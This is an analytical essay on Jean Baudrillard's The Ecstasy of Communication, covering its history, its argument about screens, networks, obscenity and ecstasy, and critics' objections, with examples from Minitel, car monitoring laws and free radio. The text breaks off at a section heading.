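# Jean Baudrillard's The Ecstasy of Communication: screens, networks and the end of the scene

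## The two texts and the kind of claim they make

*The Ecstasy of Communication* is the title of an essay (1983) and a short book (1988) by the French sociologist and theorist Jean Baudrillard (1929–2007). In both, he argues that television and the new home terminals have removed the distance people needed between themselves and their possessions, neighbours and public events. In his account, people used to look at the world as if it were a stage, but now they sit at the end of a communication line, receiving and sending signals. Baudrillard calls this condition "ecstasy", though it has little to do with joy.

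Baudrillard came from Reims, taught German in secondary schools, and in 1966 began teaching sociology at Nanterre, outside Paris, as assistant to Henri Lefebvre, a critic of everyday life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Baudrillard* credits him with more than fifty books and describes his move from a Marxist-leaning sociology of consumer goods to speculative, often aphoristic writing. The two texts belong to this later work.

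### Publication and contents

The essay, the earlier of the two texts, appeared in *The Anti-Aesthetic*, Hal Foster's 1983 collection on postmodern culture. The bibliographer Eddie Yeghiayan lists it at pages 126 to 134, in John Johnston's translation. In the same year Baudrillard published *Les Stratégies fatales* (*Fatal Strategies*), which opens with a chapter on "ecstasy and inertia", so he was already using the word "ecstasy" for more than communication.

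In 1987 the Paris publisher Galilée issued *L'Autre par lui-même* ("The Other by Himself") as a *habilitation*, the text that a French scholar submits to qualify for a professorship. It was meant to present Baudrillard's "entire work" for a degree at the Sorbonne, according to the opening pages, as quoted in Ben Attias's *Welcome to the World of Jean Baudrillard* (2011). The publisher of *The Ecstasy of Communication, new edition* (2012) calls this bid for official recognition quixotic and suggests that it may have been doomed. The European Graduate School's biographical page, *Jean Baudrillard*, says that he became a professor afterwards. The New York press Semiotext(e) published the English version, translated by Bernard and Caroline Schutze, in 1988 as *The Ecstasy of Communication*, the title of the first chapter.

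That chapter is recognisably a version of the 1983 essay. Attias quotes the essay as calling the commodity form "the first great medium of the modern world", and in the 1988 chapter Baudrillard says the same of "the merchant form". In Johnston's translation of the essay, the overexposed modern person is "a switching center for all the networks of influence", while in the Schutzes' translation of the chapter the same person is an "absorption and resorption surface". The difference matters for how passive Baudrillard thinks people have become, because a switching centre passes signals on while a surface soaks them up. But the translators may account for all the differences in wording, so it would be unwise to base an interpretation on either phrase.

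An introduction and a conclusion of two pages each enclose six chapters, with the pages as Yeghiayan gives them:

| Chapter | Pages | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| The Ecstasy of Communication | 11–27 | The passage from stage and mirror to screen and network, with the car, the home, the city and the mind as examples |
| Rituals of Transparency | 29–44 | Display with nothing left to discover: graffiti, hyperrealist sculpture, pornography, a boy living in a sterile bubble |
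| Metamorphosis, Metaphor, Metastasis | 45–56 | A history of the body, from myth and dance, through the psychology of hidden desire, to genes and neurons |
| Seduction, or, The Superficial Abyss | 57–75 | The counterweight: "seduction", Baudrillard's name for a play of appearances and secrets that resists the drive to make everything visible and meaningful |
| From the System of Objects to the Destiny of Objects | 77–95 | Baudrillard's own road from the study of signs to a theory that gives the initiative to objects |
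| Why Theory? | 97–101 | The task of theory once it stops trying to mirror reality |

Only seventeen pages are thus mainly about screens and networks, and most of the rest concerns bodies, images and seduction. In a review of *The Ecstasy of Communication*, Sarah Pawlett Jackson (2013) treats the "double spiral" of simulation and seduction as the frame of the whole book. Much of the book's difficulty arises because Baudrillard was condensing twenty years of work, so newcomers get the results without most of the reasoning. The first chapter begins, "Everything began with objects, yet there is no longer a system of objects", which makes sense only to someone who knows that *The System of Objects* (1968) was Baudrillard's first book.

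### The earlier ideas

In that book and the two that followed, Baudrillard asked what people buy when they buy things. Marx had separated a commodity's use from its price. Baudrillard added two more kinds of value, and Attias illustrates all four. A refrigerator has use value because it stores food. Goods have exchange value because a certain amount of one trades for a certain amount of another. A wedding ring belongs to "symbolic exchange", the sphere of gifts, where an object is valued for the relation between two people. Fashion has sign value because a garment or watch marks its owner's standing by differing from others, so buying a Rolex also means not buying a Seiko. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares sign value to the meaning of words, which depends on their place among other words.

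Objects signaled status, but owners also projected themselves onto them. A driver who identifies with a car feels its power as their own. In 1988 Baudrillard summed up this older relation by calling the object "the mirror of the subject", and listed the feelings that went with it: dreams of possession, loss, mourning, jealousy.

Baudrillard's position on alienation, meaning separation from oneself, from other people or from what one makes, is less consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in *The Consumer Society* (1970) he held alienation to be total and inescapable, because it was the structure of a society in which everything is for sale. Three years later, in *The Mirror of Production*, he attacked the notion itself, writing in a line Attias quotes, "What an absurdity it is to pretend that men are 'other'". In *The Ecstasy of Communication* he looked back on alienation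 almost fondly, as a condition that at least required the existence of another person.

For Baudrillard, the "spectacle" disappears along with alienation. He took the term from the Situationists, the radical circle around Guy Debord, who used it for a society's display of itself in images to people who watch from a distance. He had stopped using it to describe the present before the 1983 essay appeared. "We are no longer in the society of the spectacle", he wrote in *Simulations*, the English version of essays from 1981. He replaced it with hyperreality, a condition in which models and images no longer copy a prior reality but take its place. He defined the hyperreal as "that which is always already reproduced", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Disneyland, shopping malls and televised sport as examples.

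So the announcement of a break was not new in 1983, but Baudrillard's choice of the home as its setting was. The world of mirrors, status and spectacle that he says has vanished is the world as his own earlier books described it, so a reader who never accepted those books has less reason to think that anything has gone.

### The technology of the 1980s

Baudrillard mentions television more than any other machine and treats it as the object that best prefigures the new era. He also mentions remote control, miniature circuits and "private telematics". Telematics combines telecommunications with computing, and the word had official standing in France. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* (2017) recounts that the government researchers Simon Nora and Alain Minc proposed telematics to President Giscard d'Estaing in 1978 as the way to fix the country's telephone network, which was one of the worst in the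 industrial world.

The result was Minitel, a small screen with a keyboard that worked over the ordinary telephone line. The user dialled a local gateway, waited for a tone, put the handset back and typed a short code, such as 3615 SNCF for the railways. The network then connected the terminal to the computer of the company or newspaper that ran the service. The first service was a telephone directory, followed by banking, train tickets, news, groceries and a great deal of flirtation under pseudonyms. According to IEEE Spectrum, some households also connected the terminal to heaters, video recorders, alarms and sprinklers, which is very close to Baudrillard's picture of a home that its occupant runs from a screen.

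Baudrillard extrapolated that picture from a service that most of his French readers had yet to use. The telephone authority began trial distribution of Minitel terminals in 1981, according to Jeffrey Hart's *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* (1988), and the national roll-out followed in 1983, the year of the essay. Hart counts 700,000 terminals in April 1985 and 1.3 million by the end of that year, nearly nine in ten of them on free loan. At its height the system reached nine million homes, according to *France pulls plug on Internet forerunner Minitel* (Trecolle and Murutampunzi, 2012), published when it was about to close. Baudrillard openly acknowledges the extrapolation in the first chapter, where he asks whether his account of the home is science fiction and answers yes. He then argues that every change in the human environment so far has been towards abstraction, remote command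 and smaller size.

Early use also didn't look much like permanent connection. Hart gives 11.7 million hours of connection for the whole of 1985, which is less than an hour and a half a month for each of the 700,000 terminals of that April, homes and offices together. Some people used it far more than the average. A *Le Monde* article of January 1985, reprinted with Robert Maniquis's *Interview with Jean Baudrillard*, describes a university lecturer in Strasbourg who spent several hours a day exchanging messages under the name "Ulysses".

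In the first chapter, Baudrillard mentions neither Minitel nor home computers. He uses "private telematics" to mean a general capacity to manage work, shopping, play and social contact from one's own room. Later readers have connected this idea to digital devices. Semiotext(e) uses the phrase "digital technology" in its description of the book, and Pawlett Jackson is struck that Baudrillard wrote before Twitter, YouTube and the smartphone. The connection is natural, but it comes from these readers rather than from the chapter. When Maniquis asked him about Minitel by name, Baudrillard doubted that people had much use for it.

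### Theory as a challenge to reality

Baudrillard's most direct account of how he knows what he claims comes early in the first chapter. He says there that the analysis of consumption in the 1960s and 1970s took its material from advertisers and other professionals talking among themselves. Nobody really knew how people related to their objects, he says, just as nobody knew the reality of "primitive societies". This ignorance allowed analysts to build a myth, and it is also why he thinks it "useless" to try to verify such hypotheses with statistics. He then wonders whether talk about computing, too, means something only to people in the trade.

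This is a weak argument against statistics, because not knowing how people live with their things is normally a reason to find out. It also damages Baudrillard's own case. If nobody knew what people felt about their possessions in 1965, nobody can say that they feel it less in 1985, yet the first chapter repeatedly says they do. The passage works better as a statement about subject matter. If Baudrillard is analysing a myth, the way a society's planners and advertisers imagined life with machines, then the evidence to check would be brochures, advertisements and reports such as Nora and Minc's, rather than a survey of owners.

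"Why Theory?" goes much further. In it, Baudrillard argues that theory should challenge the real rather than reflect it or stand in critical opposition to it. Theory, he writes, "must itself be an event in the universe it describes", and it must work "at the cost of a deliberate distortion of present reality". He reasons that form should follow subject, so a theory of excess has to be excessive and a theory of simulation has to simulate. When he writes that private space has disappeared, he is deliberately exaggerating a tendency to see what it looks like at its limit, so the fact that most people still close their front doors does not refute him.

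In a conversation that Maniquis recorded in Baudrillard's Paris flat on 10 January 1985, Baudrillard said that he used "the obscene" and "the fatal" as qualifiers more than as concepts ("plus des qualificatifs que des concepts" in Maniquis's French text, *Une Conversation avec Jean Baudrillard*). They were discussing the unconscious, which he thought psychoanalysts had come to use as an explanation for everything. He suggested that this word, too, might be kept as a qualifier. The trouble starts, he said, when people capitalise such words and build elaborate theories on them. At the end of *The Ecstasy of Communication* he goes further, writing that "the fatal" and "the obscene" "are not concepts", because in this kind of writing nothing separates a hypothesis from an assertion. The 1985 remark is modest, even sensible, but the one in the book would excuse him from ever being wrong. It is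 also hard to square with the first chapter, where he states explicitly what obscenity and ecstasy are.

Pawlett Jackson argues that if access to reality is impossible in principle, Baudrillard's claims about what has happened to culture, and about its being a loss, threaten to become incoherent. He sees the tension and says that it can be sustained, but does not make clear how. Her objection is decisive against the flat denial of truth, though Baudrillard wavered over that denial. In "Forget Baudrillard", an interview with Sylvère Lotringer published in 1987 and quoted by Attias, he said "I hold no position on reality", then that the real perhaps exists, then that it does not, all while calling it the limit at which theory can do nothing more. Her objection has less force against the first of these statements, but he went on to deny that the real exists.

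In practice he does not keep to the disclaimer. Whatever the last chapter says about theory, he makes claims that can be checked. "We know", he writes, that "the simple presence of television transforms our habitat", which is a causal claim about households. He says that French radio stations have crowded the FM band until listeners no longer know what they want to hear. He also tells Maniquis about a computer trial at Vélizy, near Paris, in which people lost interest after the first fascination, and he uses it as evidence, as a sociologist would.

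His adjectives can be tested differently. An adjective has to apply to some things and not others, so if every visible thing turns out to be obscene, the word no longer distinguishes anything. Readers can also compare his descriptions with experience, and Pawlett Jackson finds the early pages on giddiness and saturation among the most compelling in the book. This is a real test, but it shows only that the descriptions fit the people who recognise themselves in them. Baudrillard declined to look for evidence for the further claim that screens and networks have changed what a person is, so anyone who cites him for it has to supply that evidence.

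## From the scene and the mirror to the screen and the network

The argument of the first chapter depends on four words that Baudrillard never defines. Near the start, he writes that "the scene and the mirror have given way to a screen and a network", then turns immediately to television. Readers have to infer what the words mean from how he uses them.

A scene is a space, like a stage, where people and things appear at a distance and something stays hidden. The French *scène* means both "scene" and "stage", and the translators use both. The mirror stands for the older relation in which people saw themselves reflected in their objects and in others. A screen is a surface with nothing behind it, on which operations and images unfold. A network is the set of connections through which information circulates and to which people must stay joined.

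A scene has a depth that a screen lacks. A theatregoer can wonder what is going on in the unseen dressing rooms, whereas a driver doesn't wonder what lies behind the number on a fuel gauge. A mirror is as flat as a screen, but people look into it to see themselves, while at a network terminal they check that it is working and decide what to press next. Baudrillard's point is that television viewers have no dealings with the studios, owners, advertisers and broadcasting law behind the screen, and don't miss them.

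### The car

Baudrillard's fullest example of this change is the car, which he describes in three stages. In the first, the car is a possession that flatters its owner, as in his early books, and the driver treats it as a "psychological sanctuary".

According to Baudrillard, the critic Roland Barthes foresaw the next stage, in which driving a car well matters more than owning one. The pleasure now comes from controlling the car and making the most of the possibilities it offers. "The vehicle thus becomes a bubble, the dashboard a console", and the landscape unrolls around it like television. The driver, once "drunk with power", becomes a "driving computer".

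Baudrillard then imagines a talking car that reports on its own condition and the driver's, gives advice, and eventually refuses to run if the driver is unfit. The exchange between driver and car has replaced speed and prestige as what matters. He connects this with an ecological ideal of moderation, in which every part of a system stays in contact with every other because one failure could bring down the whole. The car's refusal follows from that ideal, since an unfit driver is a faulty part of the system.

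Some of this is now law in the European Union, where all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026 must carry a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Service-Public's *New cars* (2026), a French government guide, describes a camera behind the steering wheel and an alert that sounds after more than six seconds of inattention at 20 to 50 km/h. The system comes on every time the car starts, but the driver can switch it off. New cars must also have an interface for an alcohol interlock, a device that blocks the ignition, but they don't need the interlock itself, according to Car-Revs-Daily's *Mandatory ADAS Systems for All Cars from July 2026* (2026).

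American law goes further on paper. In 2021 Congress told the road-safety regulator to require technology that can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation if an impairment is detected", with a rule due in three years. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the regulator's report to Congress, explains the delay. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so even a detector that was right 99.9 per cent of the time could make millions of mistakes, and no available product is close to that accurate. Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, reported that there was still no rule in late October. Some cars can already prevent the driver from starting them, but these are for people with drink-driving convictions, who have to use an interlock.

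Baudrillard was right that cars would warn their drivers, and early in suggesting that they might refuse to run for an unfit one. His explanation, an ideal of total regulation, is less convincing. NHTSA counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit, and legislators could want to reduce those deaths without holding any such ideal. A car that prevents a drunk person from driving also poorly fits his description of "a partner in a general negotiation on life-styles".

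Baudrillard also leaves out third parties. The car he describes reports on the driver only to the driver. Von Pape, Goggin and Forlano (2019), in *Cars and Contemporary Communication*, observe that conversation with cars was still rare, but that people had reason to suspect connected cars of "observing and telling on us". In the 1985 conversation with Maniquis, Baudrillard said he did not much believe in electronic checking-up on people's lives and was more troubled by the mere fact of being connected.

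### The home, and the things that become too large

Baudrillard sees the same change in the home. It used to be a stage on which people struggled with their possessions and their own image. A front room kept for visitors, with the good china on show, might be an example. Now, he writes, people conceive of the home as "a receiving and operating area". He compares the occupant to an astronaut in a capsule, running work, shopping and leisure by remote control. Even a holiday might be simulated, as pilots simulate flight. Once people attend only to their screens and terminals, the rest of the home is "some vast useless body".

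His doubts about Minitel in 1985 applied to this whole picture. He told Maniquis that the error in "all this computer stuff" was "mistaking every private individual for a scaled-down administrative body", with messages to receive and send all day. He thought most people's lives were too simple to need it. The essay has proved more accurate than the interview on this point, since a great many people now do everything on his list from a sofa. But a home can still be a stage. People who work by video tidy the shelf behind them before a call, and the call shows them their own face while they talk, so both the scene and the mirror have returned on the screen.

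The phrase about the useless body is part of a more general argument about size. As circuits shrink and control passes into smaller and smaller parts, whatever used to do the job by being large looks redundant. Baudrillard thinks this is happening to the human body, whose many organs seem superfluous now that "everything is concentrated in the brain and the genetic code". He thinks it is also happening to the countryside, because events take place in cities and increasingly at a few points within them. Time is affected too. Messages arrive at once, so dealings between people shrink to a series of instants, and the leisure hours around them are left "like an empty terrain".

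These cases have less in common than he suggests. Genes and brains direct much of what a body does, somewhat as a circuit directs a machine. But a city doesn't direct a cornfield in that way, and nothing directs time at all. His point about time is closer to an observation about boredom, and a rather good one. When a reply takes a second instead of a week, people no longer spend the week waiting for it.

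### Public space

Baudrillard says that public space, which was also a stage, is losing its shape as advertising occupies it. He uses "advertising" broadly, to include the constant visibility of companies, trade marks and public-relations people, as well as the official enthusiasm for "social dialogue" and communication in general. Advertising in this sense spreads over streets, monuments, markets and language, and eventually determines what architects build.

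Baudrillard's main example is Beaubourg (the Pompidou Centre), an arts centre that opened in Paris in 1977. He groups it with Les Halles, the old food market that became a shopping centre, and La Villette, a former slaughterhouse district that became a park and science museum, and calls all three "advertising monuments (or anti-monuments)". An ordinary monument commemorates something, such as a battle or a king, but in his reading these places display culture as an activity, with the visitors' own movement as part of the show. He writes that a "gigantic circulation, ventilation, and ephemeral connecting space" has replaced the public place. He probably had Beaubourg in mind, since its architects put the escalators and air ducts on the outside.

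This describes the building well but not the site. Baudrillard doesn't mention the large sloping square in front of Beaubourg, a public place by any ordinary standard, where people sit and watch street performers.

Baudrillard thinks private space disappears along with public space, because each leaks into the other. Television turns family life into programmes, as it did with the Louds, an American household, and brings events from all over the world into the living room.

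### The argument and its premises

Put as an argument, all this comes to five premises and a conclusion:

1. People used to treat their possessions, homes and public places as a stage and a mirror.
2. Screens and networks replace that relation with operating things and staying connected.
3. Once a small control point does the work, the larger thing around it becomes superfluous.
4. The change reaches everywhere.
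5. What drives it is the movement of technology towards abstraction, remote control and smaller size.

Therefore neither private nor public space survives as a scene.

Baudrillard concedes that the older relation to objects hasn't ended: "All this still exists, and simultaneously it is disappearing." The car gives reason to doubt that it is disappearing. In the collection that von Pape and colleagues introduce, Rabindra Ratan treats the car as a representation of its driver, a companion and a useful tool, all at the same time. Baudrillard describes much the same relations as successive stages. If they coexist, people can operate a thing and still see themselves in it.

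Baudrillard allows that the old feelings survive "in the particular", so he could answer that individual drivers prove little and that the shared idea of a good car has changed. Nathanael Bassett and Steve Jones, in the same collection, studied that shared idea in sources ranging from an early Disney short and vintage advertisements to the interface of a Tesla. They found that freedom could mean escaping surveillance in a Jeep or taking one's hands off the wheel in a Tesla, which monitors its driver closely. The older idea of freedom is still sold alongside the newer one, so the change is partial even on the evidence Baudrillard would prefer.

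The premise that the change reaches everywhere is the easiest to challenge. The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles (1991) attacked a similar claim in *The Borders of Madness*, a response to other essays by Baudrillard, on science fiction and on J. G. Ballard's novel *Crash*. She accepts that simulations are common but says that they are unevenly spread. An Iowa farmer who has spent the day inspecting seed corn and feeding hogs will not easily believe that reality and simulation have become indistinguishable. Simulations also have borders. Disneyland is surrounded by a fence, hedges and acres of parking, and visitors stand for hours in the sun before a few minutes of simulated space flight. In 1991, virtual reality users could move only as far as the headset's cable allowed.

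Hayles was writing about simulation, which differs from a network because people can be connected to a network without mistaking it for the world. Her farmer may well own a telephone and a television. But her point about unevenness also applies to networks, and the farmer is an even better counterexample to the premise about size. Iowa is just the kind of landscape that Baudrillard calls a "barren body", yet it grows food for the people in his miniaturized cities.

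Baudrillard's best reply comes from *Simulacra and Simulations* (1983), where he writes that "it is the map that precedes the territory". He could say that the farm is itself the product of models: breeders designed the corn, and a futures market priced it before anyone planted it. He could add that a border proves nothing either, because he argues in the same essay that Disneyland exists to make people believe that everything outside it is real. This clever reply works against the idea that farms are untouched, but the corn can still fail in a drought, whatever the model predicted. It also undermines the break he announces in the first chapter, since breeders and commodity markets are much older than television.

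Vivian Sobchack, a film theorist writing in the same set of responses as Hayles, was recovering from cancer surgery that had left a twelve-inch scar on her thigh. She objected that Baudrillard thinks of the body only as an object and never as something a person lives in. He could answer that he was describing an "operational definition of being", meaning what doctors and planners take a body to be for their own purposes. That is defensible as a remark about medicine, but he would have to give up the claim that most of the body has become superfluous.

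Douglas Kellner, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Baudrillard, objects that from the mid-1970s technology replaces capital in Baudrillard's account of history and political economy no longer explains anything, which results in a form of technological determinism. The first chapter fits this description well. It refers to an "irreversible tendency" towards abstraction and says almost nothing about who built the networks or paid for them. Yet Minitel was a state project, and Baudrillard knew how hard the authorities were pushing it. He told Maniquis that people "have computers pushed at them" and that one day someone would impose the machines on them. This explanation, based on policy and marketing, is better than the one in the book.

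Baudrillard's defenders can point out that he never attributes everything to technology. Rodriguez (2015) argues that the emphasis on the form of media is "not so much technologically deterministic" as a critique of the system of signs that media carry, which has destroyed older and more direct ties between people. The first chapter partly supports this reading, because it also treats the commodity as a medium, whose price lets unlike things communicate, always with the same message. On that view, the network extends something the market began, so his account does include economics. This is a fair answer to the charge that he blames everything on television, but it doesn't answer Kellner's main complaint, because an account of what markets and networks have in common still leaves out who owns them and who decides what they carry.

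Baudrillard supplied the most awkward case for his own conclusion about public space. In the conversation with Maniquis, he described how the French government temporarily banned several of the "free" radio stations, the independents that had broken the state's monopoly. One of them, Énergie, asked its listeners to demonstrate, and by his count 50,000 did. He was plainly delighted. He said the media's job is to turn a people into an audience, and here was "an audience turned into a people". Listeners who had never seen one another met in the street and were happy to find how many they were. In the terms of the first chapter, a network had produced a scene. The ban also fits Kellner's view better than Baudrillard's, because a government had decided who could use the airwaves.

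In the same conversation, Baudrillard replied that the event "had no consequences" and was really a kind of advertising for free radio; the crowd stood for nothing beyond liking the music. The claim that it had no consequences is doubtful, since Énergie, which spells its name NRJ, stayed on the air and grew into one of the country's biggest music stations. Another of his remarks to Maniquis, that "a network isn't a territory", offers a better reply. Graffiti takes possession of a wall, he explained, whereas people on Minitel speak because someone has given them a Minitel. By that reasoning, the listeners could become a people only by leaving the network and occupying a street. This preserves his claim about networks, but it also means that Paris still had public places in the winter of 1984–85 and that a radio station could fill them.

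## What Baudrillard means by obscenity and ecstasy

Baudrillard calls anything that has lost its scene "obscene", basing his definition on a pun that works in both French and English. In a scene, something is hidden from the audience, so a thing with nothing hidden is obscene, whether or not it is sexual. "Obscenity begins when there is no more spectacle, no more stage", Baudrillard writes, and everything is exposed to "the raw and inexorable light of information and communication".

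Baudrillard reverses the usual meaning of obscenity. People ordinarily call something obscene when they think it ought to be hidden, and a forbidden magazine appeals partly because the shopkeeper keeps it under the counter. In a passage from *Fatal Strategies* quoted in *De la obscenidad, o bien olvidar a Baudrillard* (Rampérez, 2009), Baudrillard presents the difference as a historical sequence. The secret came first and belonged to a play of appearances. Repression followed and gave things a depth where something forbidden could lie. Obscenity came last, in a world with neither appearances nor depth. He still compares it to pornography, but he is interested in the close-up. The nearer the camera gets, the less the viewer has left to imagine, and a camera can treat a flood or a grieving family in the same way.

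Even a false spectacle isn't obscene in this sense, because its audience keeps a distance and knows there is a backstage. Baudrillard's example of obscenity is an exhibition of hyperrealist sculpture at Beaubourg, with naked figures accurate down to the pubic hair. Visitors leaned over to inspect the skin, and some wanted to touch it. He thinks they were looking for something that wasn't there, because the figures already showed everything. But a visitor who bends down to see how the sculptor set the hairs is looking for something the figure doesn't show, and may well find it.

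In *Passwords*, Baudrillard later defined the obscene differently, as "the becoming-absolutely-real of something which until then was treated metaphorically" (quoted in Baldwin's 2004 review of the book). For instance, people used to speak of opening their home to the world as a figure of speech, but a camera crew in the kitchen does it literally.

### The Louds and the living room

Baudrillard describes a "double obscenity", in which private life flows out to the media while the whole world flows in through the television. His example of the outward flow is the Louds, the Californian family in the documentary series *An American Family* (1973), whose parents separated while a camera crew was filming them. The inward flow is everything else on television, which "unfolds unnecessarily on your home screen". He calls this pornographic because it is forced and exaggerated, as when television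 shows viewers a distant war in close-up without their having asked to see it.

Baudrillard calls the Louds' series "non-stop television", but viewers saw twelve episodes of about an hour, which the producers had cut from some 300 hours of film. The family later complained that the editing had misrepresented them, which was only possible if the series still represented them. The Louds did lose their privacy, and the wording of the 1983 essay fits that loss better than that of the 1988 book. *The Ecstasy of Communication. Critical remarks on Jean Baudrillard* (Duvenage, 2006) quotes the essay as saying that the domestic scene rested on "the minimal separation of public and private". In the 1988 chapter, the scene rests on a minimal distance and "a secret ritual known only to its actors", which would be a greater loss but one that is harder to verify.

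### The price tag and the radio dial

"Ecstasy" comes from a Greek word for standing outside oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in *Fatal Strategies* Baudrillard used it for things that outdo themselves, such as fashion, which is more beautiful than the beautiful, and pornography, which is more sexual than sex. The introduction to Gane (1993), *Baudrillard Live*, a collection of interviews, quotes other examples from the same book, including terrorism as the ecstatic form of violence and the state as the ecstatic form of society. In each example, one quality has grown until it crowds out the others.

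In *The Ecstasy of Communication*, Baudrillard reaches the idea through Marx. An object such as a table has weight, a smell, a history and a use, and nobody can know it completely. As a commodity, it has a price that anyone can read at a glance. Through its price the table "communicates" with a haircut or a ton of coal, but it conveys only exchange value. Because this message never varies, nobody learns anything from it, and only the circulation is left. He calls this ecstasy. He then applies the pattern to communication. A war, a recipe and a football result have little in common, but once someone transmits them, all three are information. "Ecstasy is all functions abolished into one dimension", he writes, and that dimension is communication.

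The analogy is elegant, but Marx's own account of the commodity supports it poorly. Baudrillard credits Marx with denouncing the obscenity of the commodity, which is "legible" where the object is opaque. In *Capital*, though, Marx wrote that value turns every product into a "social hieroglyphic", which is hard to read because a price conceals the labour and the relations between people that lie behind it. Prices also vary, and a shopper learns something when the price of bread doubles overnight. Baudrillard infers that all prices have the same content because they have the same form, and he reasons the same way about information. The inference works only for someone who already agrees that the form of a medium matters more than anything it carries.

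His radio example is more persuasive because he writes from experience. Each new FM station added to free speech, but together they filled the gaps on the dial until voices overlapped and the listener no longer knew what to listen for. "The word is free, but I am not", he writes, and he falls into "the negative ecstasy of radio". He finds the telephone just as bad, because when he picks it up, he says, the network pesters him with its "unbearable good will".

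Baudrillard mixes two complaints here. One is that signals overlap, which is an engineering problem that a regulator can fix by spacing the frequencies. The other is that listeners no longer know what they want, which is a problem of abundance and would remain even if every station came through perfectly. Only the second complaint supports his theory. It is a good one, familiar to anyone who has spent an evening unable to choose a film, but he makes it entirely as a listener. The crowded band also gave people who had never been allowed near a microphone their first chance to broadcast.

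### Hot and cool

Baudrillard divides obscenity into hot and cool. Hot obscenity is sexual and bodily, and includes the things people accumulate in private and don't mention. Cool obscenity belongs to networks and works by saturation, filling every gap between messages. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan had used the same pair of words, calling a medium cool when it demanded more participation from its audience. Merrin points out in *The horizon of a programmed reality* that Baudrillard reverses this, using "cold" to mean the dying out of relations between people.

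He extends the division with the help of the French sociologist Roger Caillois, who sorted games into four kinds:

| Caillois's term | What the player enjoys | An ordinary example | Baudrillard's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | Expression, pretending to be someone else | Charades | Hot |
| Agon | Competition | Chess | Hot |
| Alea | Chance | Roulette | Cool |
| Ilinx | Giddiness | Spinning until one falls over | Cool |

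Baudrillard thinks Western culture is moving from "hot" games such as charades and chess, which need another person, to "cool" ones such as machine gambling, which a person can play alone. The pleasure also changes, from seduction by something partly hidden to fascination with something that keeps coming.

Anyone who has watched a stream of short videos without choosing them will recognise the combination of chance and giddiness. But the person in the video may well be miming to a song, which is mimicry in Caillois's plainest sense, and comparing their view count with a rival's, which is competition. The same clip is therefore a hot game for the performer and a cool one for the viewer. As with the radio, Baudrillard generalises from the viewer to the whole culture.

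Baudrillard says the shift "does not necessarily imply a negative judgement", a caution his critics tend to overlook. He argues that pleasure and perception may be changing in ways people can hardly assess yet, and that anyone who judges these changes by the standards of the stage is likely to misread them. He was more open still in an interview that Gane reprints, where he called obscenity "another world" and compared the situation with the early days of perspective painting, when artists used the new space quite wildly before it settled into convention. He wondered whether people might find unexpected possibilities of play once the telematic world had settled too.

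Baudrillard's caution is easy to miss because his vocabulary is so judgemental. A few lines after it he announces that "in any case we will suffer", and a writer who wants to suspend judgement doesn't usually choose words like "obscene" and "foul". Rampérez detects a traditional, even Catholic, morality here, in which pleasure in images leads to fascination, fascination leads to guilt, and seeing everything is the sin. That reading may be unfair to Baudrillard's intentions, but it describes the order of events in his prose rather well.

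### Two hard cases

The examples rest on an argument about distance. To represent something, a person has to stand back from it, as a painter does from a sitter, and an image has to show some parts and leave out others. Baudrillard says that looking depends on this too, since the thing a person looks at "covers and uncovers itself". Networks bring everything close and show it all at once. Nobody can stand back any more, so nothing counts as an image, and he calls what remains obscene.

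An encrypted private chat is a difficulty for this argument. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's phone can read it. Two people can therefore be permanently connected to a network and still keep secrets from everyone else on it, including the company that carries their messages. The chat does remove the delay between them, since each can reach the other at any moment and both know it. Baudrillard treats exposure to outsiders and constant availability to one another as a single loss of distance, but these two people are available in this way without being exposed.

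Baudrillard's answer is in the chapter on seduction, where he says that the secret he cares about is "not a thing kept secret". Hidden information only makes people want to find it out, and an encrypted message is still information that someone with the key can read. A real secret is more like the unspoken rule of a flirtation, which both people follow but neither could state. On this account, encryption doesn't protect the kind of secret he cares about. But then obscenity can't simply mean that everything is visible, which is how he defines it in the first chapter.

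A carefully staged online profile is also a problem for Baudrillard's definition of obscenity. Suppose someone takes forty photographs of a holiday, posts three, and crops the laundry out of the best one. The profile has a stage, an audience and a backstage, so by the definition it is a spectacle and not obscene, although it exists only on a network. Rampérez objects more generally that not everything is visible or communicated. He adds that when a picture shows something obscene, the fault lies with the thing and not with the picture. In a photograph of a famine, for example, the hunger is what ought to offend people.

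### Acting transparent, and keeping secrets

Baudrillard had partly conceded this himself. In "Rituals of Transparency" he says that people "put on the act of obscenity", much as officials in the Eastern bloc went through the motions of ideology. He thinks sexual liberation, free expression and endless information would be unbearable if they were real. Luckily, in his view, things that are about to prove their existence completely "always undo themselves" and fall back into secrecy. The holiday photographs fit this description, since the person who posts them is performing openness while keeping the washing out of sight.

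The idea that transparency is an act is the best in the chapter. If it's right, the scene has survived, because people are only pretending to have none. Baudrillard doesn't follow this through. A paragraph later he writes that obscenity and transparency "progress ineluctably", because people's appetite for images keeps growing. The two claims can be reconciled if the appetite grows but is never satisfied, but then the culture strives for total visibility without reaching it.

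Baudrillard contrasts this striving with seduction. His example comes from *Gradiva*, Wilhelm Jensen's novel about a young archaeologist captivated by the way a girl in an ancient relief lifts her foot as she walks. Freud traced the fascination to a forgotten childhood friend. Baudrillard thinks this explanation ruins it. In his view, the step was enchanting because it meant nothing in particular, and once someone interprets it, the hero falls "into the sphere of the real and the matrimonial". Seduction in this sense leaves an appearance uninterpreted, and it fails as soon as anyone announces it, which is why he finds a provocative smile unseductive.

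At the end of the chapter, Baudrillard turns this into a strategy for the present, directed against surveillance, computer processing and every procedure that fixes who a person is. He asks how people might disguise themselves and use silence and indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls seduction a "soft alternative" that doesn't undermine existing institutions. That is right about institutions, but the strategy still has some use. The Strasbourg lecturer who called himself "Ulysses" on Minitel was already practising it. A false name gives one person some room, though it doesn't weaken the network's owner. Silence is less effective, since a company can't tell whether a silent customer is defiant or uninterested.

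### Speaking and communicating

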